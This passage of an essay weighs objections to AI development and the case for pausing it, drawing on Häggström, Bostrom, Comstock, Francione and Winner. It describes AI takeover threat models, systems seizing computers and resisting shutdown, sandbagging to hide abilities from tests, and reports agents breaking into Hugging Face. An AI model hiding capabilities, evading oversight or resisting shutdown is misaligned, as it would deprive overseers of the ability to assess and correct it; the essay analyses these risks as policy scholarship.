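It can also be unclear whether an objection is in-principle. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, classes the "responsibility gap" argument, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made popular, as in-principle. The argument is that waging war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and neither the programmer nor the commander of an autonomous weapon could be. But a legislature could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, which would seem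 to close the gap. The argument survives only if such a law would be unjust to a commander who could neither foresee nor control what the weapon did, so its classification depends on a question about fairness rather than engineering.

People also mistake how a thing is usually used for a feature of the thing itself. Sparrow's *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) discusses weapons that some philosophers consider evil in themselves because nobody could use them without harming civilians indiscriminately. An army can avoid such harm with landmines by laying them around a fixed base, in a marked area with a fence to keep civilians out, even though mines look like a clear case of such a weapon. So the usual objection to mines, though very serious, is an objection to laying them where people walk.

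### Modified crops

In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock divides objections to genetic modification into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Someone with an intrinsic objection thinks the process is wrong in itself, for example because it is unnatural or amounts to playing God. Someone with an extrinsic objection expects bad results, such as damage to ecosystems or a wider gap between rich and poor farmers.

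Comstock has an effective test for intrinsic objections. He asks whether the objector would apply the same principle elsewhere. Farmers have sold wheat and pigs for centuries, so anyone who opposes genetically engineered wheat because it turns life into a commodity should also oppose the sale of ordinary wheat. Likewise, an illustrator who thinks no machine should make pictures has to explain why she accepts cameras. She may have a good answer, since a photographer still chooses what to photograph. An objector can also be consistent by rejecting the older practice too.

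In 1988 Comstock published an article against giving cows a genetically engineered growth hormone, and he went on to oppose all agricultural biotechnology. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the intrinsic objections were weak.

Comstock also argues that extrinsic objections "cannot by themselves justify a moratorium", because the harms may turn out to be small, and nobody can find out without doing the research. He thinks a sound intrinsic objection would justify a permanent ban, whatever good the technology might have done. In a later version of the essay, he also considers objections based on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. He finds some merit in them, but not enough to give up modified crops.

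If he is right about moratoriums, the case for a pause in AI development fails, because its advocates mostly fear bad results. But the halt that led to the Asilomar conference counts against his view. Biologists began it in 1974 because of an extrinsic objection, the fear that dangerous organisms might escape from the laboratory. They could still study the risk while the risky experiments were suspended. For instance, researchers bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive long outside a laboratory, to make later experiments safer.

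Comstock's argument works well for a field of maize, where a small trial can reveal a problem before it spreads, but badly where the trial itself could cause the disaster. One of the main disagreements about a pause is which of these cases AI resembles. Opponents can fairly say that researchers might learn little about controlling stronger systems until someone builds one.

His distinction also differs from the one between in-principle and contingent objections, although people often treat the two distinctions as the same. If any superintelligence would eventually escape human control, the objection to building one is extrinsic, because it concerns consequences, but also in-principle, because no reform would prevent those consequences.

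### Farm animals

Most people who worry about farm animals want farmers to treat them better. A smaller group wants people to stop using animals altogether. The legal scholar Francione (2012) defends this abolitionist position in *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education*, arguing that no treatment, however humane, justifies using a sentient creature as a resource.

Francione gives a separate argument for readers who don't share that principle. He argues that because animals are property and protecting their interests costs money, the law protects them only where doing so brings an economic benefit. Courts usually treat whatever is customary in the industry as humane. Better protection is possible "as a theoretical matter", he says, but "highly unlikely as a practical matter". On the reform test, then, he thinks farming can't be changed to avoid using animals,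 and could be changed to avoid their suffering only in theory.

Francione's practical argument seems too strong. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012, although the ban made eggs more expensive to produce. Francione could reply that the hens were still property and that farmers still killed them, but then he would be relying on his in-principle objection. People who hold both kinds of objection often switch between them like this, and it isn't necessarily dishonest. Readers need to notice the switch, because a new law might answer one objection but not the other.

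Some people who want abolition do not demand it at once. In an earlier essay, *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, Francione quotes one of them, Ingrid Newkirk of the campaign group PETA, who supports welfare reforms as steps towards ending animal exploitation. Total victory, she says, "like checkmate, cannot be achieved in one move". Francione thinks such reforms do harm because they reassure people that eating animals is acceptable. His position requires him to oppose, or at least not help with, changes that would spare some animals pain now.

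Meat also shows why a reader should be careful about calling a feature unremovable. Producing meat seemed to require killing animals until 2013, when Dutch researchers served a hamburger grown from cow cells in a laboratory. The killing is now removable in theory, though it is too early to say whether many people will ever eat such meat.

### Five objections to AI

**Unlicensed training data.** This objection is to copying without permission, which developers can avoid. In 2023 Adobe released an image generator that it said it had trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI trained a language model only on openly licensed and public-domain text, and reported that it did about as well as older models of similar size and training compute. Nobody has shown that this would work for the strongest models, which need far more text.

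The biggest AI companies could probably afford to pay for books. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license some titles to an AI company for three years at $5,000 each, with half going to the author. At that rate, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion. Licensing the open web is much harder because millions of people wrote it and many of them can't be found. Developers could therefore stop copying books and stock pictures without a license now. For web pages, this may be possible only in theory, unless developers can manage without them or the law creates a way to pay everyone collectively.

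A licence may also not satisfy everyone it covers. Some photographers complained that Adobe had relied on terms they accepted before they knew about image generators. Others might be paid properly and still object that the program competes with them. That objection concerns a different feature and needs its own test.

Low pay for data workers is the clearest example of a feature of current practice that could be removed now. OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labelling disturbing text were worth about $200,000. At $12.50 an hour, that bought about 16,000 hours of work, so paying the workers an extra $10 an hour would have cost about $160,000. Raising pay is an obvious fix, and all that's missing is a motive to do it. A law or a union could supply one, although a contractor in another country might then offer to do the work for less.

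The psychological injury is harder to remove, because someone has to label descriptions of torture before a filter can recognise them. Existing models can now do part of the labelling, but people will probably still have to read some of this material.

All computing uses electricity, so an objection to AI using any electricity at all is an in-principle objection. Hardly anyone seems to hold it, since critics don't object to refrigerators and other appliances. They usually object to the carbon dioxide emissions, the higher bills for other customers, or the amount of electricity AI uses.

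The size of the harm needs checking too. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, repeats a well-known claim that one AI model can emit five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime. The figure comes from a 2019 estimate for an unusually elaborate search for a better model design. Google, which ran the search, later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high, which would put the emissions at about 6 per cent of one car's lifetime total. Google has an interest in a low number, but it also knew what computing the search had used. Companies now train far larger models, so neither figure is much use for judging the industry's emissions today.

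Companies can already remove emissions where they can build or buy low-carbon power, and regulators can make data centres pay for the power lines they need. Total power consumption is harder to limit. If chips become twice as efficient, a company may well train a model twice as large, so only a cap on power use or a much higher power price would hold consumption down. Governments know how to impose either, but may not want to.

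Whether better practice would remove the objection that AI will cause mass job loss depends on the kind of AI. A program that helps a radiologist read scans need not replace her. But AGI could by definition do most office jobs, and no developer could remove that ability and still have AGI.

But machines that can do people's jobs may not have to replace them. A country could reserve some jobs for people, or let machines do the work and tax their owners to support everyone else. Governments already collect taxes and pay pensions, but none has ever replaced the wages of most of its workers, and it is not clear that the owners of the machines would allow it. In theory, then, a country could remove the harm for people who fear losing their income. A pension would not satisfy someone who thinks that people need work for its own sake, but reserved jobs might.

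**Extinction risk.** The usual argument is that developers don't know how to keep a superintelligent system under control, so building one might kill everyone. Most people who make this argument think a reliable method of control could exist, but that nobody has one yet. The objection is then contingent, because the problem could in theory be fixed, and the objection would no longer apply if somebody showed that the system was safe.

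This is true of the 2023 pause letter, and even of more drastic demands. Silk quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who thought a six-month pause far too short and was willing to see airstrikes destroy rogue data centres. Yet he wrote that everyone would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions". He didn't expect those conditions to improve soon, but he didn't say they never could.

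The objection that AI could cause extinction is contingent, however likely extinction is. Silk finds the warnings "hopelessly vague", and he may be right to want a clearer account of how a chatbot could become a threat to humanity, but vagueness doesn't change whether an objection is contingent.

### Why halting and reforming cut across the distinction

People with either kind of objection can demand a halt or ask for reform, which gives four combinations.

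| | Demands a halt | Asks for reform |
|---|---|---|
| **In-principle objection** | Stop AI, which holds that no experiment could show that AGI would stay safe forever | No clear holder for AI development in general. Newkirk takes this position on animals |
| **Contingent objection** | The Future of Life Institute in 2023; PauseAI | The four researchers who replied to the 2023 letter |

The cell for in-principle objectors who ask for reform is empty for AI in general, though some come close. Purves and colleagues object in principle to one use of AI without demanding an absolute ban on it. AI Now's remarks that AI is inherently centralising also sound like an in-principle objection, but its hopes for AI that serves workers suggest that the objection is contingent. Someone who thinks AGI should never exist might also follow Newkirk's example and campaign for safety audits because audits are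 what a legislature will pass. Such a person would be hard to identify because they would publicly ask for the same things as a practice critic.

Comstock's claim thus fails in both directions. A contingent objection can support a moratorium, as it did in 1974, and an in-principle objection need not support a ban, because other considerations may outweigh it. A permanent ban can also rest on a contingent objection. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, but Sanders argued for their bill largely on the grounds that safeguards are missing, and someone might one day supply them.

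If the kind of objection doesn't determine whether someone demands a halt or a reform, much depends on whether a reform is available. An objector usually doesn't need a halt when the objectionable feature can be removed now. If it can be removed only in theory, there is no reform to ask for yet, so the objector must either put up with the harm or demand a halt until somebody finds a remedy.

That choice depends on how bad the harm would be in the meantime and whether anyone could make up for it afterwards. An employer can pay back wages with interest. A country can retrain or compensate workers, though it often does this poorly. Nobody could compensate anyone for human extinction. So people who believe that risk is substantial tend to demand that development stop until the risk is dealt with, while people who think it negligible, as many practice critics do, see no reason for development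 to wait for a remedy.

Silk's own position shows how easily people move from criticizing how AI is being done to favoring holding it back. He thinks the serious problems are predictive policing, discrimination and similar harms, all of which critics hope to reform. Yet suitable laws may take years to write, and he suggests this might be a reason to slow AI development until society catches up.

### Whether a technology can be separated from its makers

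Silk also writes that the ethical risks of AI are "mostly owing to the humans who control that AI". Anyone who applies the reform test relies on a similar idea, since they imagine the same technology in better hands. The political theorist Langdon Winner challenged this idea in 1980, when he asked whether artifacts have politics.

Winner thought that they could, in two ways. Sometimes people build a political choice into a design when another design would have worked. His best-known example is the low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. Historians have since disputed the story, but even if it is true, it is no problem for the reform test, because an engineer could have built the bridges higher.

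Winner also thought that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a certain kind of political arrangement. A country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them, even if it is otherwise democratic. Some environmentalists of the time made a similar argument about energy. Denis Hayes argued that relying on nuclear power would push society towards authoritarianism, while scattered solar panels suited freedom and equality.

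One can easily make the same argument about AI. If the strongest models need data centres that only a few organisations can afford, power would be concentrated however the industry had developed. A critic who wants frontier AI without concentrated power would then want something impossible, like an atomic bomb that nobody is in charge of. She would be objecting to frontier AI in principle without knowing it, and if she considered her objection decisive, she should call for a halt.

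The best reply is to ask how tight the connection is in each case. Winner himself separated technologies that require a political arrangement from those that merely suit it, and predictions of a tight connection have a mixed record. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and is still a democracy. Solar power has not stayed with small communities. Raman (2021), in *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, points out that the International Energy Agency, created to secure oil supplies for rich countries, now works closely with its counterpart for renewable energy. Utilities own vast solar farms and families own panels on their roofs, so the technology does not determine who owns it.

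With AI, too, some of the practices critics object to are harder to separate from the technology than others. Training a frontier model by current methods takes a great deal of money and equipment under common direction, but the owner need not be a private company. European governments jointly built the particle accelerators at CERN, which no company would have paid for, and they could build a data centre in the same way. A public laboratory would still hold a lot of power, so the objection to any small group controlling the strongest models would remain. Publishing the models' weights would partly address it, because other people could then run and alter copies, although they still couldn't afford to train the next model. Publication would also make the models harder to withdraw if they proved dangerous.

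The complaint about power therefore has at least two parts. One is that frontier training is concentrated in a few organisations, which is almost impossible to change with present methods, though cheaper ones might make it possible. The other is that those organisations are companies racing one another for profit. That could be changed, but perhaps only in theory, because no government has shown much interest in replacing them.

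Winner's challenge still has some force here. If nobody is ever going to reform the companies, a critic may reasonably treat her objection as if it were in-principle, even though reform is possible, much as Francione does with the suffering of farm animals. But she is then making a prediction about politics, which she needs to support with evidence, and her argument justifies a halt only as long as that prediction holds. If she thinks that only a public laboratory could be trusted to build powerful AI, she has a reason to stop the companies until there is one, but no reason to stop the laboratory.

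## The case for a halt until AI is shown to be safe

Most campaigners who want a halt argue that developers may soon build AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that nobody can show that it won't. PauseAI, the signatories of the October 2025 statement and Bernie Sanders all make some version of this argument.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, introduces the case for a halt with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

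Häggström admits that the taxi ride differs from AI development. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause disaster, the stakes on both sides are much greater, and the driver, unlike AI developers, asks his passengers. He thinks these differences strengthen the case for restraint. It is doubtful that the greater benefits do, because saving five minutes is a trivial gain and curing cancer would not be. The taxi example shows that a small chance of killing everyone can outweigh a small benefit, but it doesn't show how to weigh that chance against a large benefit.

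The full argument has six premises:

1. Developers can build AI that is far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power.
2. They may do so within a few years.
3. Unless they make sure that it shares human aims, such an AI may pursue other aims and kill everyone.
4. Nobody can currently show that such a system would be safe.
5. Nobody may expose everyone else to a risk this large without their consent.
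6. A halt would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.

If all six are true, developers should stop until somebody can show that such AI is safe. Häggström defends the first five. He says little about whether a halt would work or what its downsides would be, and the strongest objections concern those two points.

### Powerful AI with the wrong aims

Häggström argues that such AI is possible by assuming that evolution did not happen to stop at the highest possible intelligence, and that thinking is a form of information processing, which a computer could do as well as a brain. Both assumptions are plausible, but we can't infer from them when anyone will succeed.

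He accepts that the timing is much more open to debate. Part of his evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The trend could end at any time, and completing a long programming task is very different from taking over the world. But anyone who is sure that superintelligence is decades away now has to explain why progress will slow down. If it is decades away, a ban on superintelligence alone would stop nothing for decades and so have little downside, while a pause on all large training runs would have downsides immediately.

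The fear that such an AI would turn against people comes mainly from two ideas. *Orthogonality* means that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one that seems pointless to us. *Instrumental convergence* means that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. If it were good enough at planning, it might therefore take over computers and stop people from switching it off, without hating them. Häggström adds that today's systems already misbehave despite their developers' efforts. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a later example.

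These ideas explain what a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to do, but not how often training would produce such a goal. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Dario Amodei's complaint that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain what he has seen in the laboratory that makes disaster less likely. That is a fair request, because if AI is hard to predict, confident predictions of safety are suspect too.

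The argument doesn't require certainty about any of this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that developers will build such an AI within twenty years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall risk is then 5 per cent, or 1.25 per cent if she halves both figures. People who agree about most of the facts can still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable.

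### The burden of proof

Häggström puts the present risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He doesn't derive this figure and accepts that others may contest it. But he thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Governments treat new medicines in much the same way. A drug company has to test its product before selling it, and the regulator doesn't first have to prove that it is harmful.

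AI companies test their models. Under rules adopted in 2023, for example, OpenAI assessed each model's skill at hacking, at helping to make weapons of mass destruction, at persuasion and at acting on its own, and the results determined what the company could release. Häggström thinks such tests can't establish safety. No finite number of them covers every situation a model will encounter, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also hide what it can do during a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI revised its rules in 2025, it said it still hoped to develop tests for sandbagging.

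Testing a model also requires running it, so a model that is dangerous to run is dangerous to test, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The tests would therefore have to be shown to be safe too.

Häggström concludes that the whole procedure is, "strictly speaking, useless". That goes too far, because a test can reveal danger even if it can't prove safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 90 per cent risk would pass five such tests in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all five 33 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk would pass them 59 per cent of the time. Five passes would therefore almost rule out a 90 per cent risk but would hardly help distinguish a 10 per cent risk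 from a 20 per cent one.

It is also unclear what developers would have to show. Häggström asks for "meaningful guarantees" and compares AI developers to the physicists who built the atomic bomb, some of whom had worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report found this very unlikely but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so the project can't have ignored this recommendation when it went ahead. The physicists had a theory from which to calculate the risk, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do. The halt may never end if developers have to prove that a system is safe. If they only have to show that disaster is unlikely, someone must decide what probability is acceptable.

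### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, coined the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. The term refers to the legend of Faust, a scholar who sells his soul to the devil. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson put his own Faust parameter at 2 per cent. According to Häggström, he reasoned that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out.

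With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk of extinction means 164 million deaths on average. About that many people now die from all causes worldwide in two years and nine months.

Häggström doesn't say exactly how much risk would be acceptable, only that it is far below the present risk and far above 10⁻³⁰. It can't be zero, because even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. A risk of one in a million would mean 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. This problem hardly arises at 2 per cent, let alone at 10. According to Häggström, Amodei himself estimated in 2023 that the risk of catastrophe was between 10 and 25 per cent.

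Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude or Gemini, and the risks accumulate. Suppose each release independently has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ:

- after 10 releases, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82
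- after 34 releases, 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503
- after 35 releases, 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

Extinction thus becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release, which the industry could reach within a few years. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases, a regulator would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06 per cent.

The word "independently" matters here. If all the models share one method of control, with a 98 per cent chance of working for all of them and a 2 per cent chance of failing for all of them, the total risk stays at 2 per cent however many models the companies release. The truth is probably in between, because models have a lot in common but each stronger one may be able to defeat safeguards that worked on the one before.

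If 35 past AI releases had each had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, we would have had only a 2.5 per cent chance of surviving them all. The risk per release was therefore almost certainly lower than 10 per cent. But those models may have been too weak to take over, so we can infer little from them about a system that is strong enough.

### Consent to the risk

The passengers in the taxi can refuse, but Häggström points out that Altman has asked hardly any of the people whose lives he may be risking. The obvious model for asking them is medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this requirement gives a single non-expert a veto.

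*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines proposals to use informed consent to make it legitimate to impose the risks of new technology. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson, 2006) argues that attempts to extend the concept to engineering and planning have failed. If everyone affected by a project has a veto, no large project can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, about 8,200 people could each stop it. But if individuals can't opt out, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent.

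Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he wrote that such consent would take democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

No institution can currently hold such a vote. An American election could at most give the consent of a country with about 4 per cent of the world's people. Voters would also need to know how large the risk was, which experts can't tell them. And it isn't obvious that a majority may accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else. Democracies impose risks on people who voted against taking them, for instance by building power stations, but those risks are far smaller. Still, these difficulties count more against the companies than against Häggström, because the companies are proceeding without any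 collective consent.

A supporter of rapid development can reply that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a halt. We don't usually need people's permission to refrain from helping them, but a government that enforces a halt also prevents others from helping, so it needs some justification. Its ordinary authority to make laws may justify a short pause, but it is less clear that this authority would justify one lasting decades.

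People also make opposite guesses about whether the public would risk death for a much longer life. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a life of a thousand years.

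Decker also argues that nobody can object in principle to imposing risks on others, because we all do it when we drive. He is right that consent isn't always necessary. But the danger from one careful driver is tiny, the law limits it, and the people it threatens may drive too. None of this is true when a few companies risk everyone's lives.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom gives the most detailed case against a long halt. This surprised many people, because his earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure nearly everything they die of, including old age.

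Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people would otherwise live for another 40 years on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent, still far above Aaronson's 2 per cent.

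In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". Häggström worried that the paper would encourage that attitude in the industry. But Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he warned that it left out important factors. The figure of 97 per cent also doesn't apply to a temporary halt, because it rests on the assumption that nobody can wait and build the system later.

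A simpler sum works better for that choice. Suppose that advanced AI would end all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. One percentage point of extinction risk costs 1 per cent of 8.2 billion lives, or 82 million on average. The delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by

60 million ÷ 82 million ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

The case for a halt depends on how fast delay reduces the risk as well as how large the risk is. Suppose the risk is now 10 per cent and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year of delay removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.73. Stopping for three or four years would be worthwhile, after which development should resume. If the risk were 5 per cent, the first year would remove only half a point, and even a one-year delay would lead to more deaths than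 it prevented.

If waiting could not reduce a large risk, that risk would be a reason never to build the system rather than to pause. Advocates of a pause therefore need to explain what people would learn or do during it. Slogans about the size of the danger usually leave this out.

### How long to wait

Bostrom works out the best length of delay from similar assumptions. If *p* is the risk of launching now, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the delay that gives the most years of life is

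*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With those values, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
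| 20% | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10 per cent fall would take a risk of 20 per cent down to 18 per cent. Delays are often short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

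These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses a constant yearly rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. That is more than three times the 0.73 per cent of people who actually die each year. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so his figure exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. It implies that about 26 per cent of people would die over twelve years, whereas 60 million deaths a year would come to about 9 per cent. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, using the actual rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost twelve years, so Bostrom's own method can support a fairly long pause.

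He also tries several refinements. For example, if people care less about the distant future, the prospect of a very long life counts for less and the best delay usually gets longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, the best delay gets shorter. In most versions, the best choice is still to launch at once or wait a few years, but all of them start from the high death rate.

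### What the break-even sum leaves out

Future generations are the largest omission. Häggström cites an old estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. If their lives count equally, a year's delay that causes 60 million deaths is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by six in a billion. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Daniel Binder reached a less extreme result. He was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

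Häggström complains that Bostrom ignored these future people, but in 2025 he had himself called them "an impractical detour". He asked why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone we love by 2030. Bostrom's paper shows that the case for a long halt may need them, because it is much weaker if only people alive today count and AI could save most of them from an early death.

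Some utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, wouldn't accept that extinction must mean losing the value of all those future lives. An asteroid might leave nobody behind, but AIs that replaced us could build a civilisation. If they had experiences as valuable as ours, the loss would be much smaller, and anyone who still thought it overwhelming would be giving special weight to the human species. This is a serious challenge to one argument for delay, but nobody knows whether such AIs would experience anything. And most people who want a halt are not strict utilitarians and think it would be wrong to kill everyone, whoever came afterwards.

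The sum also counts deaths rather than the years of life each person loses. That makes little difference if AI would make everyone young again, since an 85-year-old would then gain as much as a child. Suppose instead that it gave only another 20 years to each person who would have died that year. A year's delay would then mean a loss of 1.2 billion years of life (60 million people × 20 years). Extinction would mean a loss of 328 billion (8.2 billion people × 40 years), so the delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.37 percentage points to make up for the years lost. When Decker describes extinction as merely "the shuffling up of deaths" that were coming anyway, he overlooks how much more life a child loses by dying next year than by dying at 80.

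The average also obscures a conflict between the old and the young. In rich countries, roughly one in ten people aged 85 dies within a year, compared with about one in 10,000 ten-year-olds. If AI could end death, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 10 percentage points to help the 85-year-old, but by only 0.01 points to help the ten-year-old. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gave their interests extra weight would therefore have a reason to wait less.

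The assumption that AI would end all deaths strongly favours the opponents of delay. Even a superintelligence would need time to test its treatments and get them to people. If it prevented only half of all deaths at first, the break-even figure would be half as large. Most of the proposed halts would also let people use specialised AI in medicine. If that reduced the death rate, fewer lives would be lost by waiting for superintelligence. However, the calculation leaves out wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that might kill people during the wait and that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. Including them would strengthen the case against delay.

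Many of these figures are little more than guesses, so a government can't use the calculation to decide how long a pause should last. The calculation does rule out the common claims that a halt has no downside because AI is dangerous and that a chance of curing disease justifies any level of risk.

### If others carry on

A halt may fail to reduce the risk if other developers build the same system anyway. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead, and its system would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Its closest rival is less careful, and its system would have a 15 per cent chance. If the leader stops, the world gets the system six months later and with a higher risk. This is a strong objection to a halt by a single company or country, unless that halt leads the others to stop too.

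The objection that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway has less force against a halt that applies to everyone. Häggström says that people who ask "but China?" forget that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. He adds that "if we don't do it, someone else will" may explain what companies do without excusing it. If every company reasons this way, they create the race they each cite as an excuse. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace adds that people who fear dangerous AI needn't try to build a better one first. They can also try to prevent anyone from building it.

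Whether a treaty would hold depends on what governments believe. If both the United States and China thought superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, neither would gain by cheating. Each would only need to know that the other had really stopped. But if they thought the winner would probably survive and then control the future, each would be tempted to break the treaty in secret. So people who think the danger is moderate have a harder enforcement problem than people who think catastrophe is almost certain.

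Bostrom compares three ways of pausing:

- The leading company could give up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but the current leads are only a few months.
- A government could impose a halt. That could last longer, but an exception for national security might move the work from companies to the armed forces.
- Countries could agree on a prohibition. With good inspections this might prevent that move, but it might also become permanent, and the body enforcing it could become oppressive.

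He also worries that if chips and methods improved during a pause, developers might suddenly build far stronger systems when it ended. If the effective computing power available for training doubled every year, the first training run after a five-year pause could use 32 times as much as the last run before it, and nobody would have experience with the systems in between. A halt could avoid this by also covering research on chips and training methods, or by letting training resume in small steps.

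He thinks the United States and China might manage a more limited halt if they were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Conditional pauses

A *conditional pause* starts only when tests show that a system has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help. The pause ends when the developer shows that the system has been made safe. Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal for capability thresholds would work similarly.

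The main argument for waiting to halt until a dangerous ability appears is that safety researchers could study the systems that actually worry people. Bostrom expects safety research to progress unusually fast in the first weeks and months after a developer has such a system but before it deploys it widely. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause. More people might also support such a rule, because it doesn't require anyone to stop until there is evidence of danger. If the dangerous ability never appeared, the rule would barely slow development.

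But a conditional pause depends on the tests that Häggström doesn't trust. The pause would never start if a model hid an ability, and it would start too late to make the training safe if the ability appeared during training. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below the level they fear and treating unclear results as failures. The lower they set it, though, the closer they would come to the immediate halt they were trying to avoid.

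The pause would also begin when stopping was hardest. The leading company would have a system worth a fortune, its rivals might be weeks behind, and generals would want to use it. Supporters reply that clear evidence of danger would make governments more willing to act. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger. A rule already in law, with inspectors ready to enforce it, would be more likely to hold than a voluntary promise.

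The choice between an immediate and a conditional pause depends largely on whether researchers can learn most of what they need to know about safety from today's models. If they can, stopping now gives them time to do so at relatively little risk. If they need stronger models, they may know little more at the end of an early halt than they did at the start.

### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

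David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, argues in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* that a complete stop would be easier to monitor and enforce than safety rules, which many people favor because they regard a full stop as unrealistic. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

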